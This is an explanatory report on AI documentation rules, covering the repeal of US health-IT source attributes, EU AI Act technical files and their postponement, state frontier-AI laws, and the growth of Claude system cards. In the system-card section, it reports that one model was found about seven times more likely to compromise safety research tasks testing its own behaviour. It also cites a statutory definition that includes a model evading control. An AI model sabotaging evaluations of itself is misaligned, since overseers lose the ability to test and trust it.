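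| Performance | 5 | Detects 80% of cases in the vendor's own data and 62% at the suburban hospital; fairness results for each; no study of effects on deaths |
| Monitoring | 4 | The vendor checks accuracy and fairness every year; results in this hospital's own data not available |
| Updates | 2 | Retrained every two years; faults corrected within 90 days |

A rural hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month could use this entry before switching the tool on. Based on the vendor's figure, the tool would catch 32 of the 40, but based on the outside test it would catch about 25. None of the training data came from a rural hospital, so even 25 may be too high. The hospital's committee might run the tool silently for three months and compare its scores with the diagnoses before letting it alert anyone.

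*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a sepsis tool that Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tool scored 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the vendor's information. It flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

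The rule would have closed only part of this gap. Vendors could mark some items "not available", including the results of outside tests and performance on the hospital's own data, and these are the items a buyer most needs. If a hospital added a tool from another company, the EHR vendor had to provide the fields but did not have to fill them in.

According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology trade association, vendors also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied and publicly disclose how they did so. A limited group of users at each hospital could edit the attributes. The software had to let these users send feedback on a tool and export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location.

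Doctors did not have to attest to reading the entries, and no payment depended on them, so the rule avoided the incentives that had led clinicians to pad their notes and collect paperwork for meaningful use. But vendors had no reason to check whether anyone found the entries useful.

### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal on 29 December 2025, just under a year after the requirement took effect. In ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the office wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals and clinicians would value the information when choosing a tool.

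In the 2023 rule, ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis tools, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now understood that the forecast benefits "are not being realized".

Some of the other arguments came from the EHR Association, which represents vendors. It told ONC in April 2025 that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. It also objected that certified products had to meet strict requirements while similar tools from many other technology companies did not. This objection has merit, because a hospital could buy a sepsis alert from an uncertified company that had to disclose nothing under the rule. The unequal treatment could justify extending the requirement as much as ending it, but ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat similar tools alike.

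Politics also contributed to the repeal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order on AI safety that the 2023 rule had cited, and ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC noted that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but still listed compliance with Trump's order among its reasons for repealing the requirement. Good evidence of use might therefore not have prevented the repeal.

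ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the main effective date as 28 December, so the requirement will have lasted almost two years.

ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC still removed the attributes and the risk management requirement, which were parts of a criterion that it kept.

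Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule, gives the agency's final reasons. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the comments on the attributes opposed removing them, but comments are not a vote, and people who stand to lose something are more likely to write.

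*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the estimated savings from all the rule's changes together, so the $1.55 billion doesn't show what the attributes cost. In the proposal, ONC based its savings estimates on the costs it had forecast in earlier rules. For most of the criteria it wanted to remove, it multiplied the original hours by a fraction for yearly upkeep. It knew of no published evidence for that fraction, so it devised its own method. ONC thus relied on a model to estimate the savings from removing requirements, but counted the lack of published evidence against the benefits of the attributes.

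### Committees and clinicians

The main objection to the repeal is that ONC judged the attributes by the wrong readers. A nurse on a night shift has no reason to read about training data when an alert appears. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters said that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams could ask for the attributes before a tool went live and later compare its performance with the vendor's promises.

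Low use by clinicians is weak evidence against this view. Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool sends 50 alerts a day, or 18,250 a year, and each of the ten members of the hospital's AI committee opens the entry twice that year. That makes 20 views, about one for every 900 alerts. A report that staff "rarely" open the entry would be accurate even though every intended reader had read it.

However, suggesting that administrators read the entries, rather than clinicians, does not show that they do. ONC said it had no public evidence that either group used the information, and it doubted that the information helped hospitals decide which tools to adopt.

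TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members buy the software, recommended leaving the decision-support criterion, including its attributes, unchanged. The attributes were supposed to benefit those members, and the association has often objected to federal paperwork. But its members did not have to write the entries, so they could ask for the record to continue with little burden on themselves. Vendors had the opposite incentive. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed it, though its statement did not mention the attributes.

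Some hospitals also appear to have planned to use the information. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance, makes the attributes a required item when a hospital considers a new clinical AI tool. It also says, without giving data, that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format. The handbook treats hospitals as responsible for documenting tools they build themselves, although the federal requirement covered developers of certified software. If hospitals followed this advice, the rule influenced more tools than it legally covered.

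Nonalgorithmic disputes the claim that other regulators can take over. Many decision-support tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the nondiscrimination rule is left to cover them.

### The evidence that was missing

Even if many hospitals had been using the attributes, there would have been little public evidence of it in December 2025. Committees don't publish their minutes, vendors and hospitals keep software logs private, and a study of what hospitals did in 2025 would rarely appear before 2026. The vendors wrote to ONC even earlier, less than four months after the requirement took effect.

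The sepsis forecast could not have been tested in a year either. Savings of $3 billion over ten years average $300 million a year, or $60,000 for each of 5,000 hospitals, which is too little to stand out in a hospital's accounts. The benefits would also have started slowly, because a hospital that already has a sepsis tool doesn't choose a new one every year.

Vendors could have supplied direct evidence, such as how often users opened the attributes and how often the authorised group edited them. Because they wanted the requirement repealed, they had a reason to publish those numbers if they were close to zero. ONC's explanation cites only the vendors' general statement about clinicians, so perhaps nobody had collected the numbers.

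In the same proposal, ONC used such figures to argue that it could safely stop certifying another function, which helps clinicians add outside records to a patient's chart. Clinicians already used it widely, ONC argued, citing reports that vendors file on how their products perform in ordinary use. Epic's customers, for example, had processed 66 million medication entries with the function. Those reports covered 2024, the year before the source attributes arrived. ONC could have asked vendors to include views and edits of the attributes in the next round, and it published the final rule ten months after the proposal.

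Counting views would still not have shown whether the information changed a decision, but a survey might have. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used hospitals' survey answers from 2023 and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. These figures are a baseline from before the requirement. Asking the same questions in 2026 would have shown whether more hospitals were testing their tools, one of the effects ONC said it could not find.

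A rise would not have proved that the attributes caused it, because interest in AI was growing anyway. Comparing certified vendors' tools, which came with the attributes, with tools from companies outside the program would have been more informative. If hospitals had begun rejecting or testing more of the certified vendors' tools but treated the others as before, the attributes would have been a likely reason.

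A Medicare program shows what a label would leave out, even if people read it closely. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This finding came from comparing the tool's decisions with people's, so no description written before the tool went into use could have included it. A label could still have helped a reader interpret the result, because it would disclose who pays for a tool. WISeR's vendors earn part of their income from the savings on denied requests.

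The Texas figures are public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The government also did not announce the compliance demands it sent to four of the six vendors in the first three months.

ONC's experience suggests that an overseer who requires AI documentation should decide at the start who will read it and how to check whether they do. The software that displays a model card can easily count views by type of user. An overseer could then drop the items that no committee opens and keep the ones that lead to questions for the vendor. Without those counts, ONC had no good way to separate useful items from useless ones, so it kept or dropped all 31 items together.

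### Thirty-one items as a contract term

From the end of December 2026, hospitals that want this information must ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into their purchase agreements and to require them again at each update. It also recommends that hospitals record how often staff override an alert or reverse a tool's output, since no federal rule will now require the vendor to monitor the tool after the sale.

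A large hospital group can refuse to sign a contract without the documents, but a rural hospital with 25 beds has little bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask.

Vendors may also save less from the repeal than they expect. Suppose a vendor spends 40 hours a year keeping one set of 31 answers up to date. If 300 hospital customers instead send their own questionnaires, and each questionnaire takes two hours to answer, the vendor spends 600 hours. Medical practices have had a similar problem with private insurers, which asked for the same quality information in different forms. Hospitals could prevent this duplication by agreeing on one questionnaire, and the repealed federal list is an obvious place to start.

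## Technical files under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a broader documentation duty than the one ONC repealed. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires records on every AI system it classes as high-risk. That class includes software that helps select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or identify people by their faces, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The record-keeping rules do not apply yet. Six days before the first of them were due to take effect, an amendment postponed them to December 2027.

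### Who writes, who reads and when

*Article 11* of the AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to write technical documentation before releasing a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give national authorities the information they need to check this.

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical file in nine points. The list begins with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. Later points cover the data, the tests and the changes over time. The list ends with the technical standards the developer followed, a copy of the declaration of conformity (the developer's formal statement that the system complies) and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

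*Article 17* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. These describe how the company works, so a developer with three high-risk products writes three technical files but needs only one set of procedures.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the system, report serious incidents, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

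| Record | Who writes it | Who can read it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical file (Article 11) | The developer | National authorities, and an outside assessor where the law requires one | Before release, then whenever the system changes |
| Quality management documents (Article 17) | The developer, once for the whole company | The same | Before release, with updates |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The software | The developer, the deployer and the authorities | Continuously, while the system is in use |
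| File on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | The model's developer | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025 |

The developer must keep its documents for ten years after release, according to *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The deployer might delete its logs much sooner. A job applicant who suspects an error a year after being rejected could find that the developer's documents on the software still exist but the log entry for the application does not.

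Perhaps few outsiders will ever open these files. Among the stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently need an outside assessor. A company that sells software for ranking applicants does its own assessment and signs the declaration, and an authority may ask for the file later. American clinicians attested to meaningful use in much the same way.

General-purpose models, which can write text, code and much else, have a separate file. *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, another page from Mishcon de Reya, starts with the tasks the model is meant to perform and adjusts the contents to the model's size and risk. A voluntary code of practice supplies a form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. By contrast, ONC never settled who was meant to read its 31 source attributes.

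### The postponement

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards for high-risk systems were unfinished, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Following a standard is voluntary, but a system whose developer follows one is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, each company would have had to work out from the law's general wording what an adequate file contains.

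The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own decision that the standards and other support were ready. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the German AI Association welcomed the package but objected that companies cannot plan around such a trigger. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament rejected the trigger and chose fixed dates. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are late again, they will face the same problem in December 2027.

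The postponement also treats old and new systems differently. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if the developer substantially modifies it afterwards. A developer who releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not change its design may never have to write the file, unless a public authority uses the tool. A competitor who retrains a similar tool in 2028 to correct a bias might have to write one. This gives developers a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor.

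### Lighter documentation for smaller firms

The original Act already allowed small and medium-sized companies to provide simplified technical documentation. The amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", which Orrick defines as firms that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but employ fewer than 750 people and have a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Commission must produce a simplified form, and outside assessors must accept it. The law doesn't specify which parts of Annex IV the form may shorten, so nobody can yet judge how much information will be lost.

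All small and medium-sized firms can now also use the simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to microenterprises.

Giving small companies relief is understandable, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a file, but the risk to the public depends on the system. A firm with 60 employees can sell hiring software that ranks as many applicants as a much larger competitor's product, and those applicants have the same interest in knowing how it was tested. The amendment only partly addresses this problem, by requiring all developers to keep the rigour needed for their systems to comply.

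Other changes remove duplication, which does not have the same drawback. Certain deployers must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and many will already have written a data protection assessment of the same system. They may now refer to the relevant sections of that assessment instead of writing them again. AMIA asked American regulators and payers for the same thing. The amendment also replaces a planned compulsory template for monitoring after release with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish by September 2027.

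### What the savings estimates count

News coverage suggested that smaller firms would save a great deal. Eunews (2025) reported that concessions to them, including simpler technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, gives a breakdown:

| Change | Estimated saving per year |
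| --- | --- |
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million |
| Later start for the high-risk rules | €68–204 million |
| No duty on companies to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| No registration for systems that developers exempt themselves | €0.15 million |

The first and third rows add up to €225.25 million, probably the source of the figure in the press. If so, documentation accounts for about 1% of it. Nearly all the rest depended on abolishing the duty on staff knowledge. The final law kept that duty in a weaker form, so the actual saving will be smaller.

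Even the €2.5 million seems too high. The Commission assumed that the simpler form would save 1,250 firms €2,000 each, a quarter of an €8,000 cost. It started from 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of those developers make high-risk systems. These assumptions give about 520 firms and a saving of about €1 million. The count reaches 1,250 only if the 41% is omitted.

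The Commission's estimate of the saving from the later start is based on a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question about costs, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80% if there were no standards, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Because the whole survey had only 44 responses, these percentages mean that either 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The Commission's average increase of 34% counts the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. The Commission also lists the saving as recurring every year, although a postponement can save money only until the new date arrives.

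The European Commission acknowledges that there are no reliable figures for compliance costs, since most of the Act has yet to apply. Its estimates come from a 2021 assessment, three years before the final law. That assessment put the maximum cost for a developer of a high-risk system at about €10,000 if the company already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The €8,000 in the calculation above is the share for documenting the system and providing information about it. At €40 an hour, the Commission's rate elsewhere in the document, that pays for 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work.

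*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, argues that nobody comprehensively assessed the proposals' effects and that the Commission's estimates of savings are simplistic and one-sided. The table supports this criticism, since it counts the hours companies would save but assigns no cost to the information that authorities and rejected applicants would no longer get. Consumer groups and some standards bodies also warned that a delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. This worry is reasonable, because the companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to.

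Legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to end one registration requirement. Developers of systems in a high-risk field may judge that their systems pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work, but they must still register them in a public database. According to Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection authorities objected that dropping this requirement would undermine accountability. The Commission itself estimated that registration takes two and a half hours and costs €100 per company. An authority learns from registration that the system exists and that its developer has exempted it, and would not otherwise know to ask for anything else. The final law keeps a shorter registration. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*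 (2026).

### What companies find difficult

Companies preparing for the Act complain mostly about not knowing what it requires. In the Commission's survey, 75% of respondents named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance as a difficulty, and 52.5% named delays in the standards. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% were unsure whether or how the Act applied to them, while 12% mentioned limited resources and 8% bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. These companies had not yet had to produce a technical file, so complaints about the work of writing one may become more common after 2027.

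Uncertainty also leads to extra records. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished logging plan posted by the company BAUER GROUP, treats the log contents listed in Article 12, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched, as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general. In the Act, that list applies only to systems that identify people remotely by biometric data. Hospitals made similar mistakes when they collected signatures that no law required. BAUER GROUP's misreading would cost little because the company plans to use logging software it already has, but the same mistake about records that people must write would be expensive.

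Other companies prepare too little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers tend to offer an organisational chart as proof that people oversee their AI. The chart shows who reports to whom, but not who can overrule the system, when they should do so, or what happened when they did.

Many companies will buy help with compliance. Yang and colleagues compared ten commercial products for managing AI compliance. Published prices ranged from $799 a month, for five uses of AI and two sets of rules, to about $29,500 a month. Several products turn each law into a questionnaire, so a company that sells one system in both Europe and Colorado describes it separately for each law.

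Another vendor, EU AI Act Docs, offers a much cheaper option. For $197, a developer enters details of a system and receives a technical file, instructions for use and a declaration of conformity as three PDFs. A language model writes the text and matches it to each subsection of Annex IV, according to the vendor's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. The sample file describes a fictional credit-scoring product. The price is about a fortieth of the Commission's €8,000, which suggests that the purchase covers little of the work. The vendor points out that developers must first gather the facts and that doing so will reveal what they don't know. That is true if they look for the facts, but they can also fill in the form with plausible guesses.

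### Will technical files become templates?

Annex IV, like the American billing guidelines, lists what a record must contain, so a reader can spot a missing item more easily than an untrue one. A paragraph stating that the developer "examined the training data for bias and applied appropriate measures" fills its place in the file but could describe almost any system. Vendors already sell software that writes such paragraphs, so the first condition for templated records is met.

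Doctors could bill for a higher visit level by recording extra findings, but a developer either may sell its AI system or may not, so a longer file brings in no extra money. Developers are therefore more likely to write short, generic files than bloated ones, although cautious lawyers might add material in case an inspector asks for it.

Developers also have fewer opportunities to copy than doctors do. A doctor writes thousands of notes a year and can save a few minutes on each by copying, while a developer writes one file per system and then revises it. Five weeks of work is modest for a product that will remain on sale for years, and the engineers can use the test results themselves.

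Copying could still happen, for example when a developer updates a system. The quickest way to update the file is to change the version number and leave the risk assessment as it was. Annex IV requires the file to explain how a version relates to earlier ones, which at least prompts the developer to describe what changed. Authorities could also ask for both versions and use software to highlight the differences. An inspector could then start with sections that should have changed but didn't, such as a bias section that is word for word the same even though the model has new training data.

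Text could also spread between companies. If 300 developers buy files from the same vendor, all of the files may describe the same risks in the same words. Nobody can tell yet how similar the files will be, because the duty to write them has not started. Even after 2027 the similarity may be hard to notice, since each developer keeps its own file and authorities in 27 countries will each see only some of them. Medicare's contractors had the same problem with copied notes. The EU's authorities could avoid it by pooling the files they collect and checking for repeated text.

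An authority can check a technical file by testing the AI system, whereas Medicare cannot repeat a consultation to check the record of it. If the file says that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, an inspector can submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. A developer who knows that this might happen has a reason to describe the system accurately. Such tests require enough skilled staff, and many member states told the Commission that they lacked both money and expertise.

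Developers who build on other companies' systems need accurate records too, but model cards tend to get shorter as one model is adapted into the next. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the Act now requires the original developer to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

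### A written reason for every decision

Doctors and nurses often recorded information that mainly served insurers and regulators. The developer of an AI system is in a better position, because its technical file allows it to sell the product and it can pass the cost on to customers. If 200 customers buy the system, a file that costs €8,000 comes to €40 per customer.

The deployer's staff are in a position closer to the nurse's. A loan officer who explains each decision gains nothing from the explanation, and the borrower it might help usually never sees it. Articles 12 and 26 do not generally require such explanations, but Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions for use, which can include instructions for human oversight. A developer worried about liability could tell its customers to record a reason for every decision. The developer would not pay for the staff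 time this takes, much as payers treated clinicians' time as free.

Suppose a lender's officers make 1,000 decisions a day by accepting or rejecting a credit-scoring system's recommendations. If they spend two minutes writing a justification for each decision, that takes about 33 hours a day, the work of more than four full-time employees. In six working days, they would spend as long on these justifications as the developer spent on its whole technical file.

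Officers probably would not keep it up for long. Most applications are routine, and one sentence, such as "Documents and score reviewed, recommendation appropriate", fits nearly all of them. Once officers start pasting it, the time falls to perhaps five seconds each, and the lender has 1,000 identical entries a day. Like the template of normal findings, the sentence is usually true, but it makes it hard to find the few entries that officers wrote with care.

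Alternatively, the software could log each case automatically, recording the data it used, its version, its recommendation, the officer's name, the final decision and the times. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging users' changes along with inputs and outputs. Officers would write a reason only when they overrode the recommendation. If that happened in 4% of cases, they would write 40 explanations in 80 minutes. These cases are also the most useful to the developer because they show where experienced officers think the system is wrong.

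But the log then shows little about the other 960 decisions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. An officer who studied an application for ten minutes and one who clicked "accept" without reading it can leave the same entry. As with hospital audit logs, the recorded times don't establish whether the officer read the application.

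Asking for reasons only when people disagree with the software also makes disagreeing more work. Overriding a recommendation takes two minutes of writing and accepting it takes none, so a tired officer with 30 cases left has a reason to accept. The written record would then weaken the human oversight it is supposed to demonstrate.

The lender could correct for this by having a second officer decide a few accepted cases again, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision. Repeating 20 randomly chosen cases a day at ten minutes each would take 200 minutes of staff time.

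| What the lender records | Staff time per day |
| --- | --- |
| A written reason for all 1,000 decisions | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| An automatic log, with written reasons for 40 overrides | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| The same, with 20 cases decided again | 4 hours 40 minutes |

After a month the lender would have about 400 repeated decisions. If the second officers reached a different result in 15% of them, while the first officers overrode only 4% of recommendations, the first officers would probably be accepting recommendations too readily. Written justifications could not reveal this, because the officer who made the decision would also write the justification.

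The 4% override rate and the ten-minute figure are invented, and a lender whose cases take an hour each would spend much more time on the repeated decisions. Written reasons for every decision also make more sense when decisions are few and each one is serious. Under Article 26, for example, police who use AI to search recorded images for a person by biometric data must document each use in the case file and report on their use of the system every year.

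## Safety documents from frontier AI developers

The EU's technical files will stay with developers until an authority asks to see them. Three American states have instead passed laws that require a much smaller group of companies to publish safety documents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

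The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards by choice. A system card comes out with each new model and describes its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the risks that remain. The state laws now require a version of both documents.

### What the three laws require

The laws share most of their wording. Each covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The first law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is about catastrophic risk. Its definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.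 Discrimination by a hiring tool falls outside this definition, though the tool would need a technical file in the EU.

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside testers, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

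The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Most of the required items are simple facts, such as the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card with this information satisfies the law, but so would a report of a few pages.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
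| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework | Review every year; publish a material change within 30 days, with a justification | Same | Same |
| Report on each new model | At or before release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
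| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

One framework and one report per model, written to the strictest wording, should satisfy all three states.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* contains California's penalty clause. For the smallest company in the large-developer group, a $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable, but the laws let the developer decide what to promise.

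None of the three laws requires anything like the EU's technical file. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years, but the laws set no period for keeping the test results behind the summaries. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill the governor had vetoed in 2024.

### How one developer's system cards grew

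Readers have commented on the length of Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models for two years. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) reports six pages of test results in the card for Claude 3.5. According to Willison (2025), the Claude 4 card was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) and two personal blogs, *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) and rentierdigital, give page counts for the next three cards in the table.

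| Model | Date | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 (test results only) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A little over 40 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spring 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |

The last four cards came out within nine weeks and total 1,039 pages. At two minutes a page, reading them would take about 35 hours.

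A safety document can be long without being bloated. The Mythos Preview card includes material that the 2024 card did not, on deployment risks and on honesty and evasion, along with a psychologist's analysis. Clinical notes, by contrast, grew mostly through text that readers had already seen.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of each system card repeats the one before. This would be easy, because the cards are public and the method Steinkamp and colleagues used on clinical notes would work on them too. The cards probably repeat a good deal, since each has to explain the same tests to readers who may not have seen the last one. Reviewers who follow every release already skip the parts that have changed little.

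Some errors in the cards resemble those in copied notes. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures that named the wrong model. These errors are small, and Anthropic listed and dated the corrections at the front of each card, which clinicians cannot do for an error in a patient's history.

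Other developers have published much less. In its mid-2025 comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the Future of Life Institute counted 31.5 pages in OpenAI's card for two models, about half of them on severe risks. Another card, posted on Hugging Face, had 14.5 pages, one of them on severe risks.

### What outside readers could check

The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers.

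Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported that a British government institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning to work against tests of its own behaviour. Simula's reviewers objected that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. They saw similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation and thought Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors on some points.

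A long system card can still omit information that outsiders want. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gave Anthropic zero for disclosing which of its products supplied the most user data for training. It gave this score even though the most relevant document, the Claude 4 system card, was 120 pages long.

Evidence for claims in AI model documentation is often weak. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from model cards on Hugging Face and reports by a benchmarking project. Only 38.1% were well supported, and the share was lowest for safety claims, at 26.3%. The sample did not include frontier developers' system cards, whose claims may be better supported.

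Developers keep revising their safety frameworks, which raises a further problem. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For eight pairs, the developer published its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. These eight pairs contain 392 material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment requires, when it applies or whom it binds.

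| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which commitment or group of commitments changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general area of the change | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakening changes, compared with 52% of the strengthening ones. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research originally gave twice the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. The revised version mentions only "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

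Zhu used a language model from Anthropic, one of the companies studied, for the first round of coding, and nobody else checked the decisions by hand. Labels from two other Anthropic models often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. They matched far more often on whether the account mentioned the change at all, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64% that combines the last two rows. Counting by section rather than by commitment lowers the 64% to 49%.

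SB 53 does not seem to have improved matters. The combined share was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Under the law, developers must justify a change, but they can do so without listing what changed. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a general description can satisfy that.

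Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, because software can mark up the differences between two versions in seconds, although someone still has to pick out the material ones. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes.

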